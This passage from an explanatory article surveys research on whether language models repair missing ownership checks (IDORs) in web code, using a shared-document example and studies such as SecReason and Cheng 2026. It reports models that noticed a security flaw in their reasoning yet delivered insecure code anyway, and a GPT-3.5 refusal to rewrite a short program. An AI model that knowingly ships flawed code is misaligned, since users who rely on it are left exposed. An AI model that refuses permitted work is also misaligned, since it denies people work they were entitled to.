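4. make sure that A, C and D can still read the document.

The correct lookup is longer than the owner check from the earlier examples:

```sql
SELECT * FROM documents d
WHERE d.id = :id
  AND (d.owner_id = :session_user_id
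       OR :session_user_is_admin
       OR EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM shares s
                  WHERE s.document_id = d.id
                    AND s.user_id = :session_user_id));
```

A hasty reviewer might add only the owner condition, and only to the viewing route.

| Request for document 41 | Before the repair | Owner check on viewing only | Full rule on both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A views it | document | document | document |
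| B views it | document (flaw) | 404 | 404 |
| C views it | document | 404 (wrong) | document |
| D views it | document | 404 (wrong) | document |
| B downloads it | document (flaw) | document (flaw) | 404 |

The hasty repair passes the first two tests, which cover normal use and the attack described in the review. These are the tests a developer is most likely to run.

The model can find the rule only if it reads beyond the two routes, since the evidence is in the `shares` table and the code that handles roles. Copying the finished condition to every route would also be a mistake, because on the route that deletes documents, it would let C delete a file that A invited C only to read.

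Recognising a flaw is only the first of four steps in repairing it, so the recognition rates from the self-review experiments don't measure how often models repair flaws. If a model got each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete about 41% of repairs (0.8⁴).

### IDORs in generated course websites

Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, tested repairs on websites where teachers run courses and students post, comment and hand in work. ChatGPT generated the sites in PHP, JavaScript and Python from a shared specification. Their flaws included IDORs that let one student edit another's post. Cheng wrote scripts that attempted each attack, and others that tested normal functions from accounts with the appropriate roles, so a repair that locked teachers out of their own courses should fail.

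ChatGPT-5 reviewed the code, reported flaws and patched them. If the result failed either kind of test, the model tried again, up to four passes in total. Cheng ran this process on the complete sites and on versions from five stages of development. The third stage added posts, comments and search. Its only listed flaws in JavaScript and PHP were one IDOR on posts and one on comments, and the Python version also had a cross-site request forgery flaw.

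| Third stage | Pass | Attacks that still worked | Functional tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Python | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| PHP | 1 and 2 | 0% | 0% |
| PHP | 3 and 4 | 0% | 66% |

The first two PHP passes don't show that the code had a working ownership check, because a server that returns an error to everyone also blocks every attack. By the third pass, most functions worked and the attacks still failed, which is stronger evidence of a working check. Cheng doesn't identify the functions that stayed broken, so the cause may have been an overly strict check or an unrelated bug that the model introduced.

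With flaws of every kind included, nine of the 15 combinations of stage and language passed both sets of tests after one review, and 13 did within four. The other two were in PHP, where the model blocked every attack but didn't restore all the functions. The complete sites were harder to repair. The JavaScript site needed one review and the Python site three, although Cheng reports errors alongside the Python site's blocked attacks. The PHP site never passed both sets of tests.

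This test is probably weak evidence of how often a reviewer notices an IDOR, although Cheng presents it as one in which the model doesn't know the flaws in advance. In each of the 15 cases, the model produced exactly as many reports as there were listed flaws. A blind review would be unlikely to match the list every time, especially since models searching whole applications usually miss most IDORs. Cheng may have drawn up the list from the reports, or had the model write one report for each known flaw.

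The access rule was also easier to infer than in the document application. The prompts included expectations about access control, and few course websites would let students rewrite each other's posts.

### When someone has already found the flaw

Cheng also ran a version in which the model received the flaw, a working attack and the relevant files. Of the 20 flaws in this version, 11 involved records belonging to another user or another course. ChatGPT-5 fixed ten of these on the first pass, without breaking anything the tests covered. The remaining flaw, which let a student delete another student's comment, took three passes. GLM-5 also fixed ten on the first pass and needed a second pass for the same flaw.

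So both models could write the missing checks once someone had located the problem. But a model that is told the flaw and given the files has little need to search for other routes with the same mistake. In the document application, such a test could count the viewing route as repaired while the download route still lacked an ownership check.

Flaws in established software are harder to fix. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) tests models on 46 real access-control flaws from six widely used applications in four programming languages. Each flaw comes with a written description, an account of the attack, and tests for both the attack and the application's functions. In a single turn, models repaired an average of 37.7% of the flaws. Two additions, Apply-Feedback and Navigate-and-Locate, raised the average to 66.0%. Opus 4.8 reached 75.4% with them, and Claude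 Code, running the same model, reached 79.0%.

Claude Code left about one in five flaws unrepaired even when it was given a description of the flaw. The paper concludes that the next step is to infer the precise authorization policy intended for each application, which is the second step in the document example. But the flaws it tested cover access control in general and come from existing applications, so the results don't show how often a model adds an ownership check that it left out of its own code.

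Some functions may break simply because the code is edited again. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on tasks spread over three turns, which added features, changed earlier requirements or restructured the code. None of these turns was a security review, and the main results pool 27 CWE categories without a separate figure for authorization.

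GPT-5 wrote secure, working code for 51.4% of tasks when it received the whole task at once, but for only 34.9% when the features arrived over three turns. Most of the drop came from code that didn't work, since the share that worked but was insecure rose only from 10.9% to 11.9%. Restructuring is closest to a review pass because it should leave the program's behaviour unchanged. With restructuring, GPT-5 produced secure, working code for 44.3% of tasks.

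### What ChatGPT corrected in 2023

Newer papers still cite an early result on self-correction from *How Secure is Code Generated by ChatGPT?* (2023). Khoury, Avila and colleagues asked the original ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, for 21 short programs in five languages. Five were secure against the attack the researchers had in mind, and ChatGPT corrected seven of the other 16 after further prompting.

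Both numbers need qualification. One of the 16 was a web page for which ChatGPT supplied only fragments, though these were also insecure. The results table lists one of the seven corrections for a password generator that it also marks as secure from the start.

More importantly, the researchers usually found the flaw for ChatGPT. They showed it an input that made the program misbehave and asked why, or asked about a particular weakness by name. When they asked only whether a program that processed zip archives was secure, ChatGPT said it was. It recognised the danger once they named two attacks that use zip files. *SOSecure* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2025) and *Toward Secure Code Generation* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) both describe the seven programs as self-corrected, which gives ChatGPT too much credit.

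Recognising a flaw didn't guarantee a good repair. ChatGPT explained clearly how to stop users of a file server from reaching files outside a shared folder, but added two checks that Khoury and colleagues thought a novice could get around. It also wrongly reported a flaw in a sound program, so it wasn't always reliable when it said its code was flawed.

The 2023 figures are weak evidence of how often current models repair their code, because the tools have changed so much. GPT-3.5 refused to write a corrected version of one short program on the grounds that it could not "rewrite entire codebases or applications from scratch". Coding agents now edit whole projects and can run tests on the result. The figures also don't cover ownership checks, because none of the 21 programs was used to test whether one user could reach another's records.

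The advantage of a specific hint over a general question has lasted better. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn had GPT-4o mini review flawed code and fix any security problems without changing what the code did. The model fixed 49.1%, 56.5% and 37.5% of the flaws in the three datasets tested. When they added Stack Overflow discussions in which programmers had warned about similar code, the rates rose to 71.7%, 91.3% and 96.7%.

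In one of their own examples, the repair addresses the warning but misses the larger problem. A web endpoint takes a command from the visitor and runs it on the server. The discussion warns against passing such text to a command shell, because an attacker could attach a second command to the first. The revised code no longer uses the shell, but it still runs whatever program the visitor names. It also doesn't check who may use the endpoint, and nothing in the warning would have prompted the model to add that check.

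### Noticing a flaw and delivering it anyway

Reasoning models write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, so they can review a draft before anyone sees it. In *SecReason*, Han, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined this with six open-weight models on 173 short programming tasks from two benchmarks, CWEval and SecCodeBench. The models usually drafted their code within the reasoning, and often wrote hundreds or thousands more words of reasoning before the final answer.

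Mentioning security in the reasoning did not ensure secure code. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 5.4% and 61.1% of runs whose reasoning contained words such as "secure" or "vulnerability" produced working code that failed a security test. Searching for words is a crude measure, since a model may mention one danger and overlook another.

In a second, more informative experiment, Han and colleagues told two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, that their code would run in production under strict security requirements, and told them to reread the draft and fix any weaknesses. These instructions helped a lot on tasks the models had tended to get wrong, but 187 runs still produced working, insecure code. The researchers read all 187 and found that the model had identified the potential flaw in 72% of them.

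In some of these runs, the model treated the protection as outside the prompt's requirements or as something another part of the system would provide. In others, it attempted the right defence but implemented it incompletely. One program blocked requests to private network addresses but still followed redirects automatically, so an attacker could get around the block.

A model could easily give the same excuses for leaving out an ownership check. Leaving the check to shared middleware is reasonable if the application has some, but the model has to look for it. If it finds none and still leaves the route open, a reminder to consider security may not help, because the model's reasoning has already covered security.

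### Warnings that name the flaw

Han and colleagues built SecReason to interrupt the model while it is still reasoning. The program reads the draft code as the model writes it and compares each finished statement with a set of rules. It also checks longer stretches for dangerous data flows, such as user input that reaches a database query several lines later. When a rule matches, SecReason inserts a warning that names the weakness, quotes the offending code and suggests a fix. The model then continues from that point.

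The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in secure, working code. "Later warning" means the model received the same kind of warning after finishing its answer and then rewrote it.

| Benchmark and model | No help | Prompt to self-review | Later warning | SecReason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, Qwen | 14.4% | 66.2% | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| CWEval, Gemma | 4.5% | 63.9% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| SecCodeBench, Qwen | 10.8% | 57.4% | 67.2% | 72.8% |
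| SecCodeBench, Gemma | 8.6% | 55.5% | 77.3% | 81.4% |

SecReason raised the rate from below 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1%. The starting rates are low partly because Han and colleagues kept only tasks where the model had produced working but insecure code at least once in five attempts.

The content of the warning seems to matter much more than its timing. A warning after the answer did only two to six percentage points worse than one during the reasoning, though it used at least 1.5 times as many tokens. Removing the suggested fix from SecReason's warnings lowered its success rate by 20 points for Qwen and 26 for Gemma.

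The repairs also broke some programs. On SecCodeBench, the share of programs that didn't work rose from 9.2% to 24.1% for Qwen and from 2.3% to 17.7% for Gemma. Across both benchmarks, 110 runs with SecReason produced code that didn't work. In 58 of them, the model had called library functions that didn't exist in the installed version or had used them incorrectly. In another 31, the program ran but the added protection was faulty, in some cases because it rejected legitimate input.

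### Why a pattern rule can't supply the access rule

These results also depend on having a rule for almost every flaw. A language model wrote SecReason's rules after examining insecure answers to the same 173 tasks, and the rules caught 99.7% of the insecure programs. When Han and colleagues built rules from half the tasks and tried them on the rest, the rules caught only 7.0%. With Semgrep's standard rules, SecReason produced secure, working code in 27.7% of runs for Qwen and 23.2% for Gemma. The main results therefore show what models can do with good warnings, and a team using the tool on new code can expect much weaker results.

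A larger collection of rules could narrow that gap for many flaws, but it would help less with ownership checks. As Duarte and colleagues point out, each application has its own access rule, so a pattern that catches the unrestricted query in the private document application would also flag the shared wiki.

SecReason reads only the code that the model writes, first in its reasoning and then in its final answer. When the model drafts the query, the `shares` table and the administrator role may exist only in other files. Han and colleagues tested individual functions and small programs, not changes to a large project. A general warning could prompt the model to check whether the caller may read the record, but without showing that C and D may read it too. If the model then added a plain owner check, C and D couldn't read the record.

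False warnings would also be harder to reject. Han and colleagues deliberately gave models false warnings, such as an alarm at any use of a hashing library in a task that required hashing. In the runs they examined, the model rejected the warning outright 45% of the time, and the share of broken programs rose by at most four percentage points. But in those tests, the task showed that the warning was wrong. A model writing the shared wiki from a prompt that doesn't mention sharing would have no such evidence, and might add an owner condition that doesn't belong.

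Pattern rules could still help once a team has decided who may read what. The team could put the three-part condition in one function, `documents_readable_by(user)`, and write a rule that flags any query on `documents` that doesn't use it. This would be a good way to catch the forgotten download route. The team would have to exempt code that legitimately reads every document, such as a backup job, and would still need to test the function with A, B, C and D.
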